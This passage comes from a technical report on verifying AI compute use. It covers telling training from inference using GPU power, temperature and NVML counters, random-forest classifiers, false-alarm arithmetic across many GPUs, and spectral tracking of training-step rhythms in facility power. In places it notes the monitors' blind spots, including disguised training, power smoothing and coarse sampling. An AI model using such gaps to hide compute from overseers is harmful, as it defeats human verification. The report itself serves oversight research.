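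Their recordings exaggerate how much smoother inference is than fine-tuning, because they used the sensor's instantaneous reading for fine-tuning and a smoothed average for most of the serving runs.

### Measured levels on H100 and Blackwell servers

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of a whole eight-H100 server at its power outlets once a minute. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured the power draw of one GPU in each of several eight-GPU Blackwell servers 20 times a second and reported averages as a percentage of the GPU's limit. The table's H100 rows are Latif and colleagues' medians, and its Blackwell rows are Zand and colleagues' percentages converted to watts. ResNet and ViT-Large are image-recognition models.

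| Hardware | Workload | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server | Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Eight-H100 server | Training ResNet, small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Eight-H100 server | Training ResNet, large batches | 6.26 kW |
| Eight-H100 server | Fine-tuning a model based on Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW |
| Eight-H100 server | GPU stress test | 7.97 kW |
| One B200 / one B300 | Training ViT-Large | 930 W / 1,012 W |
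| One B200 / one B300 | Inference with ViT-Large | 970 W / 1,045 W |
| One B200 / one B300 | Training ResNet | 580 W / 506 W |

A GPU's power level is weak evidence of whether it is training. On both Blackwell chips, inference with ViT-Large used slightly more power than training it, and training ResNet used about half as much as either. ResNet consists of many small operations, and the GPU is probably idle for part of the time between them. ViT-Large, like language models, consists of a few large matrix multiplications, so its figures are more relevant to large training runs. Zand and colleagues also tested language models but published no power figures for them in their main comparison. Their averages also cannot show dips in power within a training step.

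Idle power also varies. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100. Wang and colleagues measured about 126 watts on most of their H100s when a model was loaded and waiting for its first request, but one of their servers drew only 78 watts with a model loaded. A verifier might use the gap to tell an empty GPU from one waiting for requests, but exceptions like this make the method less reliable.

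### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines generation with weight updates, and its power curve depends on whether the same GPUs do both. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that generation can take more than 70% of the time for each update. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes two shorter phases, in which the GPUs score the generated tokens and copy the new weights to the program that generates text.

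If training alternates with other work on the GPUs, each phase can last long enough to show up in infrequent readings. In *ScaleRLT* (2026), a job on eight GPUs took about 70 seconds per update, including 30 seconds (43%) of training. A controller that reads power once a second would collect about 30 readings in each training phase and 40 in the rest of the cycle. If the two differ in power, the alternation should be easy to see.

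Many developers instead run generation and training on separate GPUs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports GPU power during the training of Olmo 3, an open language model. The GPUs that generated text drew around 600 watts, while those that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent most of their time waiting for new text. A verifier looking for training among the highest-power GPUs would pick out the generators. Viewed individually, the generators would look like busy inference servers and the trainers like lightly used machines.

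### Why temperature adds little

A GPU's power can change within milliseconds, but its heat sink has to warm up or cool down before the temperature settles. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, started a heavy computation on an NVIDIA L40S, a smaller data center GPU. Power jumped at once from 45 to 349 watts, but the temperature took about two minutes to climb from 30 to 66 °C.

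A simple model treats the GPU and its heat sink as a single object:

temperature change = R × ΔP × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here ΔP is the change in power, R is the eventual warming per watt, and τ is the time taken to complete 63% of the temperature change. Benda and colleagues' figures imply an R of about 0.12 °C per watt and a τ of perhaps 35 seconds. If power swung by 300 watts once a second, the temperature would move by only about 0.2 °C, because each swing would reverse long before the heat sink could warm or cool much. A 300-watt drop lasting 30 seconds would lower the temperature by about 20 °C.

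The real temperature ripple is probably larger than 0.2 °C, since the silicon heats up faster than the metal attached to it. But power readings would show the same swings far more clearly, and temperature also depends on fan speed, the incoming air and the GPU's position in the server. Temperature is mainly useful as a rough check on average power over several minutes, such as for flagging a GPU that reports 100 watts but stays as hot as its neighbors at 650 watts.

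### Other work that looks like training

Scientific computing is the hardest workload to distinguish from training. HPL, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, solves a large system of equations and consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Vercellino and colleagues ran it on H100s and measured an average peak of 696 watts, just below the GPUs' power limit. Simulations of weather or molecules can resemble training in the pattern of their power draw as well as its level, because the GPUs compute one time step, exchange results with their neighbors and start the next, and they also save checkpoints.

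Stress tests draw about as much power as training, but their power varies differently over time. In Latif and colleagues' measurements, a program that only multiplies matrices used 0.6% more power than fine-tuning. The program does not need to pause for other GPUs, as training does, but readings taken once a minute could not show that difference.

Cryptocurrency miners compute hashes, short codes derived from data, continuously for hours or days. Their GPUs do not need to exchange results, so power should be flat, with no dips shared across GPUs. Direct evidence is scarce. Benda and colleagues tested a "proxy miner" that drew a steady 87 watts at 0% reported utilization. They describe this as characteristic of mining, which is doubtful because the program was a modified matrix multiplication and a real miner has every reason to keep the GPU busy. Their "training" workload was also only a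 repeated multiplication. A more useful result is that, at 100% utilization, a program limited by memory drew 237 watts and the repeated multiplication drew 349 watts. Hashing methods that depend on memory would probably draw power closer to the lower figure.

Sustained prefill can look like training too. Using a model to sort or index millions of long documents requires almost no decode, so the GPUs process large batches all day. Some companies also run chatbot prefill and decode on separate GPUs. The prefill GPUs can stay near their limit when demand is high, while *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the decode GPUs' power as flat.

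### Ten minutes at one reading a second

With values typical of these measurements, two H100s can both average 600 watts over ten minutes while running different workloads. The first is part of a large training run with a step of 1.2 seconds. In each step it draws 680 watts for one second, then 350 watts for 0.2 seconds while it waits for other GPUs. After five minutes the run saves a checkpoint, and the GPU draws about 130 watts for 30 seconds. The second GPU serves a chatbot with steady traffic. Its power varies between about 550 and 650 watts, with brief rises when long prompts arrive.

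If a controller takes instantaneous readings, about one in six would fall during a dip in the training GPU's power. The readings would show two distinct levels, but their order would not directly reveal the 1.2-second cycle. If each reading is instead an average over the past second, the values would stay between 614 and 680 watts, much like those of the serving GPU. The checkpoint would be obvious with either kind of reading.

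| Feature | Training GPU | Serving GPU | At one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dips within a step | 330 watts, every 1.2 seconds | None at a fixed interval | Rhythm obscured; two levels visible only in instantaneous readings |
| Prefill peaks | None | Brief and irregular | Mostly lost |
| Checkpoint | 30 seconds near idle | None | Clear |
| Timing across servers | All pause together | Mostly independent | Clear for long pauses |
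| Utilization | Near 100% outside the checkpoint | Near 100% | Little difference outside the checkpoint |
| Temperature | Falls and recovers with the checkpoint | Nearly steady | Clear, but repeats the power reading |
| Daily cycle | None | Follows users' waking hours | Clear, but takes a day or more |

Older equipment would lose more. Patel and colleagues list an interval of five seconds or longer between out-of-band readings of GPU power on their A100 servers. Few researchers have recorded a controller's readings on newer machines. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) read the controller's sensors once a second on a server with two Blackwell GPUs, and the sensors' CPU power readings were within 0.6% of those from the CPUs' own counters. But the GPU readings came from NVML on the host.

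The timing of pauses across servers is probably the most useful feature that remains. A single GPU that drops to 130 watts for half a minute may have crashed or run out of requests. If 2,000 GPUs drop within the same two seconds and recover together, they are almost certainly working on one job, though that job could be a simulation rather than training. In inference, only the few GPUs that share one copy of a model pause together this way. The contrast can remain visible even when readings are infrequent. In Azure's clusters, with one reading every two seconds, the largest two-second change was 37.5% of provisioned power in the training cluster and 9% in the inference cluster. An operator could narrow that gap by smoothing the power curve.

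## Telling training from other work with one reading a second

Researchers were identifying programs from their power draw before anyone proposed doing so to enforce AI rules. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one sensor on the power feed of a rack of 36 servers without GPUs, recorded 120 readings a second and reliably identified six of ten scientific programs. Programs with nearly constant power were among the hardest to tell apart. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the approach on one server's CPUs and got F1 scores of 98% and 85% in two experiments (F1 counts both missed and false identifications). They attached their own power meters because readings from the server's built-in management interface were too coarse. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*,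 studied GPU jobs. Their best classifier used a minute of readings from seven in-band counters and picked the correct neural-network design out of 26 in 93% of cases. Every job in that test was AI training, so the result shows only that training runs differ from each other.

One project did use the management controllers' own feed, on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 4,626 servers and 27,756 GPUs. Summit's controllers sent out power and temperature readings once a second (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021, *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer*). Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, averaged each server's power over ten seconds and grouped jobs by the shape of their power curves. Their classifier put jobs into the right one of 119 groups 86%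 of the time, but that figure covers only about 60,000 of the 200,000 jobs they started with, because the rest did not form large, uniform groups. The groups also describe the shape of the power curve, not the kind of work, and most machine learning jobs fell into the same high-power, compute-intensive category as most aerodynamics jobs. The method needs the scheduler's logs to match servers to jobs, and an outside verifier may not have them.

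### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether one reading a second can reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one machine. During each job, a program on the host read nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, core clock speed, memory clock speed, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The jobs took about 65 hours in total, averaging just under three minutes each.

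| Kind of work | Runs | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | 180 standard training runs, such as ResNet and GPT-2; 224 distributed runs, some with models of up to 70 billion weights; 42 LoRA fine-tuning runs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like inference or non-AI work |
| AI inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image recognition, 39 of speech recognition, image generation and similar |
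| Non-AI work | 185 | 65 scientific computing runs, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 idle GPUs, 14 others |

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the collection contains no inference service with many simultaneous users. A verifier would probably see this kind of permitted work most often, and batching gives it the high, steady power that is easiest to mistake for training. The collection also has no listed category for reinforcement learning, and no job used more than one server.

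### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. A window contains 30 readings of nine counters, or 270 numbers. From these they calculated 166 features, each a single number that summarizes some property of the window:

- 117 are basic statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, the maximum and the spread.
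- 15 are autocorrelations for power, utilization and memory in use. An autocorrelation measures how closely a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted in time, in this case by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds.
- The other 34 include ratios between counters, growth in memory use, the strength of any repeating pattern in power, and the share of time the GPU was idle.

The two H100s from the ten-minute example show how such a feature can help. In instantaneous readings taken outside the checkpoint, the training GPU averages 625 watts, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 123 watts, or 20% of the average. The chatbot GPU averages 600 watts, with a standard deviation of about 29 watts, or 5%, if its readings are spread evenly over their range. The averages are too close to tell the GPUs apart, but the relative spread separates them clearly.

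A decision tree classifies a window of readings through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether the relative spread in power is above 10%, and then whether memory use is growing. The program that builds the tree uses windows with known labels and picks, at each step, the question that best separates training from everything else. A single tree built this way tends to fit chance patterns in those windows and does worse on new data.

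A random forest reduces this problem by combining many different trees. Rahman and Tajdari used 400. They built each tree from a different random sample of the windows, and chose each question from a random dozen or so of the 166 features. The forest averages the trees' answers into a probability that the GPU is training. On the same data, the forest was right 98.2% of the time, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, was right 89.8% of the time. The gap suggests that much of the information is in combinations of features. For example, Benda and colleagues simulated a data theft on their L40S that drew less power than an idle GPU, and they could pick it out only by combining the low power with raised PCIe traffic.

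For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. The second separates training from inference using the shape and timing of the readings, without the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed.

To test the forest, they divided the runs at random into five groups and tested it on each group after fitting it on the other four. They kept all windows from one run in the same group. Neighboring windows share half their readings, so splitting a run across groups would have put near-copies of the test data in the fitting data and made the score too high. Repeats of the same workload could still fall in different groups. There were about nine runs per workload, so the fitting data usually included other runs of the workload being tested.

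### How often the forest was right

Across all nine GPU models, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of training windows (the detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised work, but the figures must include disguised training because, according to a footnote, they cover all 1,396 runs that produced at least five readings. On undisguised runs alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100%.

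| What the fitting data left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The test run, with disguised runs included | 98.2% |
| The test run, undisguised runs only | 100% |
| Every run of the test workload, undisguised runs only | 97.6% on average |
| Every run on the test GPU model | 100% on eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |
| Every GPU model but one, tested on another (both data center models) | Above 90% |
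| Every GPU model but one, fitted on a consumer model and tested on a data center model | Often below 50% |

The 97.6% is the most relevant figure for a verifier, because a real data center will run programs that the verifier has never recorded. It is an average over roughly 90 undisguised workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari do not report how the errors were spread across them. The forest could have made an occasional mistake on every workload, or it could have got two workloads wrong every time and the rest right. The second would be worse for a verifier, because a customer whose program was misclassified would trigger alarms for as long as the program ran. The detection rate fell as low as 43% on unfamiliar disguises.

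Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Five readings are too few to show much of a rhythm, so the forest probably gets most of its information from levels, spreads and relations between counters, which can be as clear in five seconds as in a minute. Watching for two minutes instead of 30 seconds therefore barely helps if the verifier only calculates the same features over a longer window.

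### GPU models left out of the fitting

A forest fitted on eight GPU models worked almost perfectly on the ninth, which matters because a verifier cannot record every workload on every new chip before it goes on sale. The only imperfect result was for the B200, where Rahman and Tajdari give 99.4% in their text and 99.8% in a table. However, the other eight models had run many of the same workloads, which made the test easier, so it shows that the forest can recognize familiar programs on a new GPU.

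Fitting on a single GPU model works less well because many of the trees' splits compare a reading with a fixed threshold. An idle RTX 5080 draws about 22 watts, so a tree fitted on that card might class anything above 50 watts as busy. An idle H100 can draw more than 70 watts, so that tree would always class it as busy. Memory thresholds also transfer poorly. On the laptop's RTX 4050, which has 6 gigabytes, a threshold of 4 gigabytes may separate large jobs from small ones, but nearly every language model on an H100 uses more than that. If all the readings from a new GPU fall on the same side of each threshold, the tree classifies them all the same way. This probably explains the scores below 50%, which are worse than chance.

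When the readings come from several GPU models, the tree-building program must choose thresholds that work on all of them or favor features that don't depend on the GPU's size, such as relative spread. Fitting on a variety of GPUs seems to matter more than fitting on the one being tested. A forest fitted and tested on the laptop alone scored 95.1%, while one fitted on the other eight models scored 100% on the laptop. The B200 may have been the exception because it has more memory and can draw more power than the other models. A future GPU with a much higher power limit could cause more errors until the verifier adds recordings from it.

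### What a management controller could reproduce

All these results depend on NVML, which requires software running on the host. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a management controller's feed or refit the forest without some of the counters to see how much accuracy falls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) accepts their result for operators who are not hiding anything, but tests a separate current probe instead of repeating their experiment.

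The feature list shows how much a controller might lose. The table covers the 132 features that are basic statistics or autocorrelations. Its last column is based on OpenBMC's code and NVIDIA's command list.

| Counter | Features | Available to a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 18 | Yes |
| Temperature | 13 | Yes, on most recent servers |
| GPU utilization | 18 | In NVIDIA's command list, but not in OpenBMC's code |
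| Memory in use | 18 | In NVIDIA's command list, but not in OpenBMC's code |
| Memory utilization | 13 | In NVIDIA's command list, but not in OpenBMC's code |
| Core and memory clock speeds | 26 | In NVIDIA's command list, but not in OpenBMC's code |
| PCIe traffic in both directions | 26 | Only through NVIDIA's finer activity counters |

A feed with only power and temperature would support 31 of these 132 features. Of the other 34, a controller could still calculate the strength of a repeating pattern in power, but not growth in memory use or the ratio of power to utilization. If the GPU responds to every command on NVIDIA's list and the controller publishes the results, nearly all 166 features could be available.

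The number of lost features is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, because many features overlap. When Tang and colleagues ranked their features by usefulness, the top three included the variance of power, which any controller could supply, and the variance of GPU utilization. The other was a measure of how GPU utilization moves with what they call CPU utilization, though they may mean memory utilization, since the data set contains only GPU counters. Their task was different, but the ranking suggests that losing utilization would seriously reduce accuracy.

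A forest refitted on power and temperature would probably still separate training from idle GPUs, light inference traffic and steady mining. Busy inference services and scientific simulations would be harder to separate because their power draw can closely resemble that of training. Rahman and Tajdari could measure how much harder without more GPU time, since they already have separate recordings of each counter.

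Even a counter available through both feeds can give different readings in each. With one-second averages, like those from the H100 server, the standard deviation of the example training GPU's readings falls from 123 watts to about 20, or 3% of the average. That is less than the chatbot GPU's 5%, so a tree that labels a GPU as training when its spread exceeds 10% would label both as inference. A verifier would have to fit the forest on recordings from the same kind of feed it plans to use.

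Faults in the telemetry also matter. On one HPE server model, GPU temperatures read through Redfish were wrong, according to an advisory that BugZero reposted, and HPE advised customers to use an in-band tool until it had a fix. On Summit, Shin and colleagues found that each power reading was a half-millisecond snapshot, which the system time-stamped 2.5 seconds later on average and sometimes as much as five seconds later. If that delay varies, it blurs any feature that compares one second with the next. Added together, the readings differed from the building's own meters by 11% on average, but they rose and fell in step with them, so they were still good enough to follow changes.

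In-band collection can also be too slow. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for a telemetry pipeline used on GPU servers, gives a default interval of ten seconds for GPU and memory utilization. At that rate a 30-second window contains three readings, too few to calculate most of the autocorrelations.

Rahman and Tajdari took one measurement from outside the machine, by connecting a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to a smart plug and comparing the plug's readings with NVML's. During ordinary workloads, each additional watt that NVML reported came with about 0.97 additional watts at the wall, although single readings were typically about 38 watts away from the fitted line. The power counter therefore tracks real consumption reasonably well. They did not try to classify workloads from the plug's readings alone, which would have been the closest thing to an out-of-band test.

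The recordings also differ in timing. The average run lasted under three minutes, so loading and start-up make up a large part of the data, and some features measure how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds. A controller that begins watching a month into a run would miss its start. Missing it might not reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues got better results from the middle of a job than from its first minute, probably because most jobs load their data similarly.

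### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, all doing inference, and a verifier classifies each of them every 30 seconds. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the forest would wrongly flag about 306 GPUs as training in each round, which adds up to about 880,000 false flags a day. The true number could be higher or lower, because Rahman and Tajdari measured the rate on a mixture of inference, non-AI work and idle GPUs that didn't include a busy multi-user service.

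The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common training is. In the experiment, 97.4% of flags were correct, but 62% of the runs were training. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were training, the forest would flag 99 of them along with 303 of the other 9,900, and about three out of four flags would be wrong. The verifier could require a higher probability before flagging a GPU, but it would then miss more training.

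A better remedy is to wait for several windows. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one window makes a mistake in the next no more likely, the chance of five false flags in a row is

0.0306⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

The next table applies three possible rules to the 10,000 inference GPUs, using 30-second windows that do not overlap. The last column gives the chance that one check catches a GPU that is training.

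| Rule | False flags a day, if errors are independent | Training caught in one check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on any single window | About 880,000 | 98.9% |
| Flag when three of five windows agree | About 1,600 | Over 99.9% |
| Flag when all five windows agree | About one a week | 94.6% |

Checking neighboring GPUs together can help in the same way, because a large training run normally uses all eight GPUs in a server. Suppose the verifier raises an alarm only when at least five of the eight are flagged in the same window. If errors are independent, the 1,250 servers would produce about five false alarms a day in total, and the verifier would catch almost every server that was training on all its GPUs.

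Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a GPU usually runs the same program from one window to the next. If the program's readings look like training now, they will probably look like training in an hour. The study included 537 runs of inference or non-AI work. A false-positive rate of 3.06% could mean that the forest misclassified 3% of the windows in each of those runs, or every window in about 16 of them. In the second case, all three rules in the table would flag the same 306 GPUs all day.

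A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of repetition runs out. If the errors in any two windows have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n windows is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 windows in ten minutes are worth 1.9 independent windows, and no number of windows is ever worth more than two.

Errors on neighboring GPUs are probably correlated as well, because the eight GPUs in a server often share one copy of a model, and a customer may run the same program on hundreds of servers. Rahman and Tajdari provide some evidence of which programs might be mistaken for training. They tested 286 hard cases of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of the cases (35%), the ratio was in the same range as for training. These included some cases of language-model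 prefill and some of image recognition in large batches. The 35% is not an estimate of the forest's error rate, because they chose difficult cases and tested a much simpler method. But a company that indexes documents with sustained prefill might run one of these cases on a thousand GPUs for weeks.

Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 GPUs run programs that the forest always mistakes for training, and that the other errors are random. Requiring three of five windows to agree would remove nearly all the random errors, but the 200 GPUs would stay flagged no matter how long the verifier watched. If those 200 all belong to one or two customers, the verifier could clear them with one or two inquiries. A different kind of evidence would also help more than additional windows. A full day of readings, for example, can show whether a GPU's load follows users' waking hours, which a 30-second window cannot.

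## Finding a large training run by the rhythm of its steps

A verifier can also look for a large training run by comparing power draw across many GPUs. Few other programs make the power draw of thousands of GPUs rise and fall together, and this shared rhythm may be detectable even in measurements of a whole building.

The usual tool for finding a rhythm is a power spectrum. It treats the measured curve as a sum of sine waves and gives the strength of each frequency. An irregular load spreads its variation over many frequencies. A load that repeats at a steady rate concentrates it in a narrow peak at that rate, called a line, with further lines at multiples of the rate. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the amplitude of each line for a load that switches between two levels:

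Aₕ = (2ΔP / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

Here ΔP is the difference between the two power levels, and D is the share of each cycle spent at the higher one. The number h is 1 for the main line, 2 for the line at twice that rate, and so on. The training GPU's power in the ten-minute example drops by 330 watts for 0.2 seconds of every 1.2-second step, so its main line is at 0.83 hertz (cycles per second), with an amplitude of about 105 watts.

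If 10,000 GPUs follow this cycle in step, their lines add up to about 1.05 megawatts. If each GPU started the cycle at a random moment instead, most of the variation would cancel out, and the total would grow only with the square root of the number of GPUs, to about 10.5 kilowatts. The line is strong because the GPUs wait for each other. A busy inference service runs many independent copies of a model, so it should not produce such a line.

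Measurements from real clusters support this. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a large training job on H100 servers, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Krajacic and colleagues describe swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds.

The rate depends on the job. A step takes as long as its arithmetic requires, plus any waiting:

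computing time per step = 6 × weights × tokens per step / (GPUs × operations per second per GPU)

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion weights on 16,000 H100s, processes 16 million tokens per step and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed. Each step then takes about six seconds, which puts the line at 0.17 hertz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds per step for H100 clusters, so the rate of about one step per second in the published models is near the fast end.

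### Why the cadence moves

Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so a single slow worker, called a straggler, delays the whole job. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each using at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each would have run without stragglers. It found that stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Often the cause was that engineers had given one group of GPUs too large a part of the model, or that some GPUs had received longer texts than others. Faulty machines were rarely the main cause.

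A badly divided model slows every step by a similar amount, which lowers the line's frequency but leaves it sharp. Uneven texts change the length of each step at random, which widens the line. Only a slow change during the run makes the line wander. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) cites reports that overheating GPUs, overloaded CPUs and congested network links can cut a job's speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours, as well as a daily change of 1–2% due to temperature. For a cadence of 0.9 hertz, the daily change moves the line by less than 0.02 hertz, but a 20% slowdown moves it to 0.72 hertz.

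Large, frequent changes in step time are probably not typical within a job. Lin and colleagues found that slowdowns usually lasted for the whole job, and that nine out of ten steps were no more than about 6% slower than expected from the job's overall pace.

### The two-phase model

Companies rarely publish detailed power recordings of whole facilities, so researchers who study them often use a model. The one by Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, was designed to test whether training could cause oscillations in the power grid. It divides each training step into a high-power phase, when the GPUs compute, and a low-power phase, when they exchange results. The length of step i is

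Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ))

where f₀ is the job's basic cadence and ξᵢ is a random number, drawn anew for each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Power is close to P in the high phase and, for training, averages about 0.7 × P in the low phase. The model adds a small random change to the level of each phase and some faster noise within it. Fine-tuning follows the same pattern with different values.

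| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 hertz | 0.3–0.7 hertz |
| Share of each step at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% |

Ko and Zhu took the training values from published reports, including grid-monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz. They assumed, as an educated estimate, that one large training run accounts for 90% of a facility's fluctuating load, with the rest split equally between smaller training runs and fine-tuning. They could not compare the results with private recordings, but the simulated curves looked similar to public ones, and researchers at AWS and Meta said the behavior matched their experience. The 30% drop is cautious, since Choukse and colleagues report that power can fall close to the idle level while GPUs communicate.

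Ko and Zhu's model excludes inference, which they treat as small, intermittent and mostly located elsewhere. That may be acceptable in a study of the worst power swings on a grid, but a verifier needs to know whether training can be distinguished from a large inference service.

### A simulated facility and a line tracker

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power of a facility with one dominant job, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, using Ko and Zhu's 90-5-5 split. The dominant job is training in half of the traces and inference in the other half. They let the dominant training run's cadence drift slowly around its base value.

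Kimpson and colleagues' simulated inference load has a constant base plus random variation from decode between 0.1 and 4 hertz. This variation grows and shrinks over several seconds to represent the changing mix of requests. Brief prefill peaks arrive at random, about one every 12 seconds. The researchers deliberately made the variation large by treating the whole service as a single copy of a model instead of many copies whose fluctuations partly cancel. The simulated inference therefore varies more than training in the relevant frequency range, but it has no spectral line. They based the load's structure on how inference software works and chose the amplitudes themselves, without checking them against recordings.

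Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates a spectrum for every frame. Side by side, the spectra form a spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The detector then looks for a bright path across the grid, between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, that changes frequency only slowly. The score of a trace is

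V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

- N is the number of frames, so V is an average per frame and does not grow with the length of the trace.
- kⱼ is the path's position in frame j, as one of 23 frequency bins, each 0.0625 hertz wide.
- L(kⱼ, j) is the contrast, or how far that bin stands out from the rest of its frame. It is the natural logarithm of the bin's strength divided by the median strength of all 23 bins. A bin ten times as strong as the median adds about 2.3.
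- λ × |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| is a penalty for changing frequency. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1, so moving to a neighboring bin costs one point and jumping five bins costs five.
- "max" means that the detector keeps the score of the best path.

Some bin in every frame is bright by chance, so without the penalty the best path could jump between unrelated bright spots and score well on pure noise. A path that follows a real, drifting line loses a few points to the penalty but gains more in contrast. The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm to avoid scoring all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths. At each frame it keeps only the best path ending in each bin, which takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for the whole trace.

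Even inference traces get a positive score, because the detector always finds some best path. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set the threshold at about 0.91, the level that 1% of simulated inference traces exceed. The best path in one inference trace they show scored 0.73.

### Results when the operator hides nothing

The tracker detected every simulated training run when the cadence's drift had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 hertz. It detected 99% at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz, the largest drift tested. A simpler filter for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 hertz of drift and 23% at 0.4 hertz. A drifting cadence spreads over many frequencies in a five-minute spectrum but hardly moves within a 16-second frame.

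All these traces are simulated, and nobody has yet reported testing the tracker on the power feed of a real training cluster. Kimpson and colleagues recorded a single A100 during training, but its power draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts with each step, because a lone GPU never waits for others.

The comparison with the fixed filter also depends on the drift model. The simulated cadence loses most of its correlation with earlier values after about 50 steps, so with 0.1 hertz of drift it can move noticeably within a minute. If slowdowns last as long as Lin and colleagues found, the fixed filter would probably do better than 59% on most real runs. The tracker's advantage would then matter mainly when clusters are unstable or operators vary the cadence on purpose.

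At a false-alarm rate of 1% per trace, a facility without a dominant training run would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute traces. Kimpson and colleagues also designed a test that combines the scores from a whole day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

Programs other than training can have a steady rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

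- a program that performs complete training steps but discards every update to the weights
- a program that calculates gradients and never applies them
- a non-AI program whose power follows a training-like cycle
- a power controller that oscillates at 0.4 hertz
- an inference service whose requests come in waves, 0.9 times a second

Two of the three classifiers tested combined the tracker's score with other features of the power curve. All three labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. A better classifier would not solve this, because the first program draws power exactly as real training does.

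The controller and the non-AI program are the more practical concern, since an honest facility might run either. On the A100 tested, the card's power management produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. In a large facility, such lines should largely cancel because the cards are not synchronized. Power swings from scientific simulations would not cancel, because their GPUs work in step. According to OLCF, the computing center that runs Summit, large jobs there can cause swings of several megawatts many times in a single run, and some swings reach 7 megawatts in under a minute.

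A detected line is therefore evidence of a large synchronized job, not specifically of training. That evidence is still useful if the operator has declared that the facility serves only chatbot users, because neither a simulation nor a training run fits that declaration. It is much less useful at a university computing center.

### Reading a one-second rhythm once a second

Kimpson and colleagues varied the simulated meter to find the minimum the tracker needs. It works with at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Equipment between the GPUs and the meter must also not filter out frequencies near the cadence. Detection falls to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with 20 readings a second that each average over a full second.

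Slow sampling moves the line to a false frequency, an effect called aliasing. With one reading per second and a step cadence of 0.9 hertz, the GPUs complete 0.9 of a step between readings. If the first reading falls at the start of a step, the second falls 90% of the way through a step, the third 80%, and so on. The pattern repeats after ten readings, so the cadence looks like a ten-second cycle, or 0.1 hertz. A cadence of 1.1 hertz produces the same false frequency. At exactly 1 hertz, every reading falls at the same point in the step, so the rhythm disappears.

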